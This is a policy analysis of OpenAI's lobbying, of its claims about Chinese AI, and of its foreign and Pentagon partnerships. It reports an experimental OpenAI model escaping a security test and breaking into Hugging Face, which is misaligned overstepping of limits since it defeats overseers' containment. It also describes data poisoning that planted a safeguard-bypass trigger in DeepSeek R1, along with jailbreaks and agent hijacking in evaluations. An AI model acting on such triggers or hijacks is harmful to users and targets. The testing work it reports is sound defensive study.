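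Competition with China is a better reason to subsidise materials than data centres. China dominates the supply of several materials and could cut it off, which is a reason to pay for production elsewhere. American technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres without the credit, so much of the money might go to projects they would have built anyway.

### Did OpenAI want a federal guarantee?

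On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI infrastructure. Friar said guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, so lenders charge less interest and taxpayers take on the risk.

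After an outcry, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that she had only meant that the government should "play its part" in building industrial capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. On 6 November David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry. Hours later Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. When reporters found the request for a wider tax credit in Lehane's letter, the company replied that this was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to PYMNTS.

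Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, in which the guarantees are for manufacturers, but not with *Electrons Are Destiny*. In that paper, OpenAI supported guarantees that would let AI companies buy American-made chips, and listed lower financing costs for those companies among the benefits. Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre. Friar had also been talking about paying for chips, so her first remark was close to what OpenAI had published less than two months earlier.

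Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2025), accused OpenAI of seeking to pass its risks to taxpayers. Her letter of 18 November went too far in saying that OpenAI wanted guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centres. Lehane had asked for that money to go to makers of industrial materials and grid equipment. She was right that the tax credit would subsidise data centres directly. A credit is also more generous than a guarantee in one respect, because the government pays it whether or not the project fails.

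### Federal help and local opposition

The government has been more willing to help with permits and the grid than to pay AI companies. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and told the Commerce Department to start an initiative that could offer the projects loans, guarantees and tax incentives. In October the Energy Department asked federal regulators for standard rules on connecting large users to the grid, a request Lehane welcomed. The next month the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

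Extending the tax credit to data centres would take an act of Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the White House whether it supported the idea, but it had not replied by late January 2026, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

By then electricity bills had become a political problem. Fortune reported in 2025 that data centres had raised a typical Ohio household's bill by at least $15 a month. The IEA finds that data centres don't have to raise prices, and that the effect depends largely on who pays for the new plants and power lines. In January 2026 OpenAI promised to pay for its own power supply, batteries and grid upgrades so that its sites would not raise local prices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises AI data centers won't raise local electricity prices*.

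On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about water use, air pollution and electricity bills. Building more power plants might lower bills, but it won't win over people who don't want a data centre nearby.

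OpenAI could take the votes as support for its warning, since local voters in China have no comparable way to stop a project. But the votes also complicate its account of democracy. In *Electrons Are Destiny* the company wrote that in free societies "infrastructure gets built because people want or need it", and it cited ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users as proof of demand. Someone can use ChatGPT every day and still vote against a nearby data centre. Lehane's letter offers a partial answer for transmission lines by proposing that federal regulators get more power to overrule states that block them. Congress could try the same with data centres, but it would then be overruling people who had just voted against them.

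## Are OpenAI's claims about Chinese AI borne out?

Several of OpenAI's claims about Chinese AI are borne out, but its claim of state control is not. Government testers have found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives and, in some areas, help with dangerous requests that American models refuse. The American lead in AI is also narrow, as OpenAI said, though it has not clearly shrunk since. But there is no public proof that the Chinese state runs DeepSeek or has made it sabotage a model.

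DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 reasons at length before it answers, it came close to the best American models, and anyone could download it for free. In his submission two months later, Lehane treated it as a measure of how the contest with China was going, and made five claims:

- DeepSeek is "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled".
- The Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm.
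- Chinese law obliges it to hand over user data on demand.
- Its models more willingly explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.
- America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

A former State Department official writes in Just Security that federal testers examined DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department's leaders left the results unpublished for months.

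### Money and control

When Lehane wrote, DeepSeek's known funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also founded. Lehane gave no source for his claim that DeepSeek was subsidised. The best official support came later and covers the industry as a whole. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. That makes some help for DeepSeek likely. But a subsidy doesn't establish that the state controls the company, and OpenAI asked Washington for tax credits and loans in the same submission.

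Much of the evidence for Chinese state control of DeepSeek shows only that the state uses its models. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP cited reports that military hospitals and mobilisation planners had deployed them, and that police forces were building them into surveillance systems. These reports are a good reason to worry about what the Chinese state does with AI, but they don't show who directs the company, because any army can download the models. The committee's term, "CCP-aligned", is easier to defend than Lehane's.

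The Party controls every Chinese company in a weaker sense, since no independent court would stop it from closing one or detaining its founder. If Lehane meant that, he was right, but it isn't specific to DeepSeek.

### What Chinese law permits and what has happened

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. Beijing could therefore order DeepSeek to hand over chat logs or alter a model, and the company would find it hard to refuse.

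DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that the company had also sent prompts to a firm linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without users' consent. Neither fact shows that an intelligence agency has read the data, but such a handover would be secret, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

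The privacy risk applies to DeepSeek's app and online service. Someone who downloads the model and runs it on a private server need not send DeepSeek anything. Lehane blurred this distinction when he wrote that users give up their privacy in exchange for a "freely available" product.

Manipulation in the form of censorship is well documented. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones. The amount depends heavily on language. In CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

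Lehane warned that Beijing could have a model altered to cause harm, which would be worse than censorship. No public case of this exists, but it is technically plausible. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, describes how a Western researcher working alone planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek collected the text as training data, which gave its R1 model a hidden trigger that the researcher could use to bypass the model's safeguards. In another experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters. A developer could do this to its own model far more easily than an outsider could.

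These triggers are very hard to find, so a model that passes testing may still contain one. That supports Lehane's advice to keep DeepSeek's models out of critical infrastructure, even without proof of sabotage. A foreign government could reason similarly about American models, although American companies can challenge an order in court.

### Do Chinese models help more readily with harmful requests?

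Lehane's evidence was a test by the American networking company Cisco, in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. OpenAI's own GPT-4o failed on 86 per cent of them, and its newer o1-preview on 26 per cent. So the test showed that R1 was bad at blocking harmful prompts, but also that American models varied widely.

CAISI's 2025 results are better evidence. With a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow these instructions. In simulation, some sent phishing emails or passed on login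 details.

Later Chinese models are harder to summarise. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai, another Beijing company, formerly called Zhipu, released in June 2026. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. No public hijacking attack worked on it. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

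Lehane was therefore right about DeepSeek in 2025, and partly right about Chinese models since. But none of these tests supports his explanation that the models' behaviour reflects the Party's contempt for American intellectual property. GLM-5.2's better results suggest that much depends on how hard a developer tries.

The bigger problem is that anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals out of it. The House Homeland Security Committee says this takes a few thousand dollars of compute for Z.ai's newest model. The committee also describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But American open-weight models carry the same risk, and refusals can also hinder defenders. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* how an experimental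 OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate.

### How large is the American lead?

To measure the gap, CAISI combines a model's scores on many tests into one estimate of ability. The statistical method accounts for how hard each task is, so CAISI can compare models that took different tests. The lag is the time since an American model reached the same level. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result for DeepSeek's newer model. UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, has made similar comparisons of hacking skills.

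| Chinese model | What was measured | Lag behind the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months (level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Longer simulated attacks | 7 months (level with Anthropic's Opus 4.5) |

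A lead of four to eight months is narrow by most standards, but it is much less clear whether the lead is narrowing. Mahmood cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and the overall figures for 2026 include some above that average and some below it. The best support for Lehane comes from hacking, where UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

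In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) on the evaluator Arena's rankings. A week later, British and American testers published much weaker results for Kimi K3 on cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 real software flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did about 20 times.

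Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap may be wider on the private test because developers can tune a model to a public test but not to one they have never seen. The tests also involve different tasks, so the scores don't prove this.

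A lag measured in months can also mislead, because if models everywhere improve faster, a steady seven-month lag means a growing difference in what they can do. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag itself may soon grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek tests, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He was crediting the administration's policy, whereas Lehane, who called the US lead "not wide", was asking for a new one. The measurements fit Lehane's description better.

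### The distillation memo

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the strong model to grade the new model's attempts. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones.

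On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House's China committee a memo titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek's employees had used third-party services to hide their origin, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. It also described networks of unauthorised resellers. Mahmood adds that OpenAI reported similar behaviour by several other large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and some activity from Russia.

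The evidence came from OpenAI's internal review, so lawmakers had to trust the company's reading of its own records. Other American developers have made similar accusations. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. Anthropic also competes with these companies, but the two American companies' claims together make it likely that the practice is real and happens on a large scale.

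Suspicious accounts are evidence that someone collected outputs, but they don't show how much those outputs improved a finished model. Mahmood thinks distillation explains why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, though he concedes that the effect is hard to estimate. He may be right, but the gap could also stay steady because companies read the same papers and copy each other's products.

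Mahmood quotes OpenAI as asking the government to work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". OpenAI also warned that copied models often lose their safeguards, including those on biology and chemistry. Lawmakers could easily have read the memo as a case for more drastic measures. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, takes the memo as a sign that China is using distillation to get around chip controls.

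The memo also served OpenAI's business, because free models threaten a company that charges for its own. Stronger defences would have a drawback too, since companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, as Toner (2026) told the Senate.

### Why free models are a problem for "democratic rails"

Lehane's idea of "democratic rails" assumes that countries will depend on a supplier. A government that uses ChatGPT relies on OpenAI's servers and continued permission, but one that has downloaded Kimi or GLM can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to its own language and laws, and keep it if relations with Beijing or Washington worsen.

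For a country that fears being cut off from American AI, this is a better offer than an American company's service. It also makes Lehane's proposed bans hard to enforce, because customs officers can't stop a download the way they can stop a Huawei server.

This freedom is limited because the largest models need hardware that few countries own, much of it still made by Nvidia. Future models may not be free. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees see a deliberate strategy of creating dependence, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described it as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

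Moonshot also has a simpler commercial reason for giving its models away, since releasing the weights lets companies with more chips serve the customers it can't. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

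Lehane wrote in March 2025 that choosing between open and closed models was "a false choice" and that America needed both. That August OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger could run on a single high-end chip and the smaller on a good laptop, which suited users who wanted to run AI on their own equipment.

The gpt-oss models were competitive at first. CAISI found that gpt-oss scored higher than DeepSeek V3.1, which came out the same month, on one set of hacking problems (50 per cent against 40) but lower on software engineering (43 against 55). CAISI's figures also imply that people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often in its first month as they had DeepSeek's R1.

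Chinese developers then pulled ahead by releasing better models every few months. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. Its figures overstate China's share of all AI use because they leave out ChatGPT and customers who buy directly from OpenAI. But they cover developers who can switch easily, and those developers were mostly choosing Chinese models.

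Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese models. Price explains much of this. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Chinese models aren't always the cheapest, since CAISI found in 2025 that one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less. But the House committees concluded in November 2026 that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

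OpenAI has since seemed divided over open models. In July 2026 it signed a letter with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others calling for "a strong, open ecosystem" in the United States, according to MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026). Dean Ball, who leads the company's work on strategic futures, warned the same month that the world might turn into "a dystopian hellscape" if most AI came to run on open-weight models. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

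A company can support open models of moderate ability and oppose open models at the frontier without contradicting itself, but this position leaves China with the most capable open models. If OpenAI released stronger ones, it would win back some users, but it could not stop a repressive government from using them.

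## Must OpenAI's government partners meet its democratic principles?

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for foreign governments, in May 2025 without requiring partners to be democratic or to respect human rights. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, whose hereditary rulers hold all executive, legislative and judicial power. OpenAI has since limited what any government may do with its models, and in July 2026 it said it would weigh a country's democratic record before doing police or national security work there. Whether those limits are enforced depends largely on whether OpenAI is willing to refuse a valuable partner.

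### What each side gets

On 7 May, OpenAI (2025) offered partner countries money for a fund for local start-ups, in addition to the data centres and localised ChatGPT. In return, partners would invest in Stargate. The company wanted ten such projects in the first phase.

| | Provides | Receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner country | Part of the cost of its data centre, investment in Stargate, money for the start-up fund | Computing power on its own soil, localised ChatGPT, support for local companies |
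| OpenAI | Its models, expertise and some start-up money | Customers, shared building costs, more compute |
| US government | Export approval and diplomatic support | Foreign investment, wider use of American technology |

The US government has a strong say in these partnerships because it controls chip exports. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reports that OpenAI would work closely with the US government to decide where the company could deploy its technology.

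Ten days after the launch, OpenAI added a statement on security, in which it promised to protect its models against theft and insider threats and to approve every person and organisation with access to them. It would also assess each new model before deploying it, because some models might be too risky for some locations. These measures protect the models from spies and from the partner itself, but they don't protect the partner's citizens from their own government.

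Neither document makes respect for democracy or human rights a condition for partners, though OpenAI wrote at the launch that it was critical to respect both. The offer was for countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails", and an undemocratic government could have that preference too. Two months earlier, however, Lehane had wanted Washington to make countries commit to democratic principles before they could buy chips freely.

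According to OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang*, the programme is now led by George Osborne, a former British finance minister, and has expanded beyond data centres to education, health, cybersecurity and disaster relief.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI announced its first partnership on 22 May 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, describes a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Those 200 megawatts would power and cool roughly 110,000 chips like the H200. The partners are the Emirati AI company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Emirates also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites.

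OpenAI described the programme as "rooted in democratic values" and the planned partnerships as the start of a "democratically powered AI network". Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* promoted an interview in which Lehane presented the Emirati project as a chance to innovate within "democratic rails".

The United Arab Emirates is far from democratic. Freedom House, a Washington research group, rates it Not Free in *United Arab Emirates* (2026). The country scores 18 out of 100, with 5 of 40 points for political rights and 13 of 60 for civil liberties. Political parties are illegal, and the only elections are limited ones for an advisory body.

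Freedom House's 2025 internet survey gives the United Arab Emirates zero out of six on state surveillance, the worst possible score. In March 2025, two months before the OpenAI deal, the Emirati supreme court upheld 15-year prison sentences for five human rights defenders, including the blogger Ahmed Mansoor, over what they had written online.

OpenAI's main local partner, G42, is also close to the security services. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

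The data centre is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus that President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled in May 2025. War has since changed the plan. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces identified Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video.

*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials will probably spread the rest of the campus across several sites and may put some of it underground. The $30 billion first phase is expected to go ahead with better protection against air attack. In late October, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) still gave 2026 as the expected start for the first 200 megawatts.

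Altman signed four agreements for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, before the building was finished (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Under one, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it. Another agreement brings AI to investment analysis at Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor. A five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, covers government, businesses and schools.

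Checking food imports is harmless and probably useful, but a similar system could check social media posts against the laws under which Mansoor went to prison. No public evidence suggests that the Emirates have used OpenAI's models this way, and OpenAI's rules would forbid it.

### Terms on surveillance and speech

The terms the two governments announced for the campus mostly concern who gets the computing power. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirates committed to strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to work on better checks of customers' identities. They reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE includes no terms on surveillance or censorship.

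The limits come instead from OpenAI's two sets of general rules. The company's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how they apply to localised models.

The first set covers every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI promises not to let its models enable persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation of people. It also promises to safeguard users' privacy.

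The second set covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language and tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

OpenAI published this in February 2026, amid reports of a special version of ChatGPT for the Emirates. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* described a model fluent in the local Arabic dialect that might come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the model said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. According to the same report, as quoted by Amrani (2026), the model is for the government's own use. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available, with changes where Emirati law prohibits certain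 content.

So it matters which set of rules applies. A monarchist slant in the ordinary ChatGPT would break the rule on balance. A model for officials may not count as a consumer product, and the rules that cover every deployment don't require balance, although large-scale propaganda could count as manipulation. A slanted chatbot does little harm when it drafts letters in a ministry's own voice, but it would be much worse in a classroom, and the agreement with Inception42 includes schools.

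The rule on disclosing omissions is quite valuable to ordinary users. If someone in Dubai asks about Mansoor and the law requires an omission, the rule lets them know that, whereas a censored newspaper would hide it.

But asking the question also leaves a record. OpenAI promotes local data centres as a way to support a country's sovereignty over its data. Local storage puts data under the protection of independent courts in Estonia, where OpenAI is piloting a localised ChatGPT for students, but it may put data within reach of the police in the Emirates. This sovereignty belongs to the state, and users in an authoritarian country often need protection from the state.

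### Does keeping out China justify the partnership?

The best argument for working with the Emirates is that they would otherwise work with China. They have money, energy and large ambitions in AI, and would have gone ahead without OpenAI. The Straits Times reported that they agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, a concession the US could hardly have won by refusing to sell.

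American operators on the site could also cut off an abusive customer, which neither OpenAI nor Washington could have done if G42 had bought Huawei's chips and downloaded a Chinese model.

This is a fairly convincing case for the deal, although China could not easily have supplied a comparable data centre in 2025. The promise to cut ties also has to be verified, since a company can keep a Chinese partner through a subsidiary.

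The deal's benefits are a poor reason to call it democratic, because they would be the same if OpenAI called the project "allied AI". Calling it "democratic" also implies something about how people in the Emirates live under AI, which the announced terms do little to support.

The deal also shows that Washington had leverage. The Emirates wanted the chips enough to change their relations with China and to invest in the United States. Perhaps they would have rejected a demand to free Mansoor, but they might have accepted a narrower condition, such as outside audits of how the police use the models.

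OpenAI's July 2026 principles for national security work improve on the 2025 offer. In them, OpenAI says that being an American ally or partner is "not enough on its own". It will also consider democratic governance, individual rights and the strength of oversight, and may suspend or end a partnership if a government keeps departing from the principles. It also says it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. If applied strictly, this would rule out most security work in the Emirates, which have no independent courts and no elected body with power over the police.

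OpenAI's security partners so far fit the principles better than Stargate UAE does. OpenAI named eight countries, all democracies, that had recently joined its programme for sharing cyber defence tools: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands.

The principles have two large gaps, though. They cover only police and national security work, so they don't apply to the agreements on permits, investment and schools. OpenAI also compares its future decisions under the principles to a body of case law, but promises to share those precedents only within the company. The public might therefore never learn whether it had accepted or refused a request from Abu Dhabi's police.

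### The agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's principle against governments using AI to amass power should also apply to the United States. On 27 February 2026 the company agreed to supply AI for classified work at the Pentagon. Anthropic, which had failed to reach its own deal, doubted that the contracts it had seen would prevent mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the agreement has better safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It announces three "red lines" and publishes some of the contract. The contract's wording is narrower than the red lines.

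| Red line | Contract wording, 28 February | What the wording leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring with some constraints, and perhaps data that the government buys |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | Cases in which no rule requires it |
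| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Decisions that need no such approval |

Apart from these limits, the Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes". The contract therefore mostly repeats existing law, which the Pentagon's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret.

The gap on bought data was serious because American agencies can buy location records and other personal information from data brokers without the warrant they would need to demand such data from a phone company. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with commercially bought data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

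This was a big improvement after three days of work, but the clause still covers only intentional surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, that means mainly citizens and permanent residents, so the clause doesn't protect a foreign student in Ohio. OpenAI's July principles are broader, because they define domestic surveillance to include surveillance of anyone within a government's jurisdiction. OpenAI says these principles apply to its Pentagon work, but they bind only OpenAI, because the Pentagon has agreed only to the contract.

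OpenAI responds that it doesn't rely on the contract alone. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters, and involves security-cleared engineers and researchers in the work. It can also end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it. These protections are useful because OpenAI may be able to detect a violation itself, whereas an ordinary software supplier would have to trust the customer.

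They are less complete for weapons. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which it does not supply. That probably rules out a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its signal. But a model in the cloud could help select targets for weapons that stay connected. In July OpenAI wrote that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", although they need closer review when they bear directly on the use of force.

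The company also says that weaker laws in future would not weaken the agreement, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. But the passages it published give a date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The added clause on surveillance refers to "applicable laws", which could equally mean whatever laws are in force at the time. A court might have to decide which meaning applies, though a dispute over classified work might never reach one.

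Amnesty International also questioned OpenAI about military uses. In its May reply, OpenAI (2026) argued that democratic security and human rights are closely connected, and that AI with proper safeguards could help democracies protect people and deter aggression.

There is a democratic argument for deferring to the law, because an unelected company that blocks lawful government work puts its own judgment in place of an elected government's. But the Pentagon is only one part of that government, and Congress had no role in negotiating the contract. OpenAI says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. A law would be better than a contract because it would bind every supplier and would not depend on one company's willingness to give up the revenue.

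### Helping the overseers

In August OpenAI set out plans to support the bodies that are supposed to check such work. Besides giving them the $5 million in help, it intends to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind a decision that officials made with AI. A reviewer could see what an official entered, what the model produced and which other software the model used. The oversight body would keep control of the evidence and findings, and OpenAI would have no part in judging the government's conduct.

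Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 400 intercepted messages and then recommends an investigation. An inspector would need the full record, not just the recommendation, to check whether the model misread a joke as a threat. OpenAI is also right that a small office can't check thousands of decisions this way by hand.

The help is modest, however, and some of it consists of credits for OpenAI's own products. An inspector who uses an OpenAI model to check an agency's use of OpenAI models may miss mistakes that both models make. The company promises to make the tools work with other developers' models "where feasible", which would reduce this problem.

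Better tools also don't help overseers who have been fired. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct in federal agencies, in his first week back in office in January 2025.

### Hendrix's objection

Five days after OpenAI launched its programme, Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit site Tech Policy Press, wrote that he doubted close partnership with the US government would advance democracy. He cited the state of American democracy and Marietje Schaake's argument that American technology companies that support the Trump administration are helping to undo an international order based on law and democracy.

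Hendrix also thought the language of democracy masked a commercial plan. The day after the launch, Altman told senators, "we want the whole world on the US stack", by which he meant everything from American chips to services like ChatGPT. Hendrix expected the plan to require compromises, and quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said that partnering with states raises serious questions about protecting human rights against government demands. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE ten days after his article appeared.

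The best reply is that the United States is more than its current administration. Freedom House lowered the country's score to 81 in 2026, its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). But Freedom House still rates the country Free, with the same score as South Africa and 63 points more than the United Arab Emirates. American courts can still rule against the government, and Congress can still change the law. If companies with some scruples refused to work with the Pentagon, it would buy from less scrupulous ones. The revision of 2 March suggests that a supplier can get better terms by continuing to negotiate.

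This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that OpenAI should not work with the US government at all. It does not resolve Hendrix's doubt about the programme abroad, because a partnership with a democratic government will spread democracy only if somebody in the negotiation asks for it. Washington coordinated the Emirati deal closely, and the deal delivered the administration's priorities of chip security, investment and distance from China. Advancing democracy in the Emirates was apparently not one of those priorities.

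### What a partner keeps if service stops

A partner also has to consider what happens if OpenAI or Washington withdraws. OpenAI offers "sovereign" AI, but a country can control its data without controlling the model that processes them. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) says that local computing power is particularly useful "where jurisdiction matters". A hospital, for example, may have to keep patients' records in the country. Local storage doesn't fully prevent American access, because a 2018 law lets American courts order American companies to hand over data they control abroad.

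In Abu Dhabi, G42 will build the data centre while OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service. The consequences of a break would differ for each part of the system:

| Part | After a withdrawal |
| --- | --- |
| Land, buildings and power supply | Stay with the Emirates |
| Chips already in place | Would keep working, but replacements need American approval |
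| Day-to-day operation | G42 would have to replace OpenAI's and Oracle's staff |
| OpenAI's models | Lost, since nobody may have access without OpenAI's approval |
| Government data and rules prepared for AI | Should remain usable with another model, after testing |

This risk is realistic. Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026, and a ministry that had rebuilt its permit system around either one would have needed a replacement immediately.

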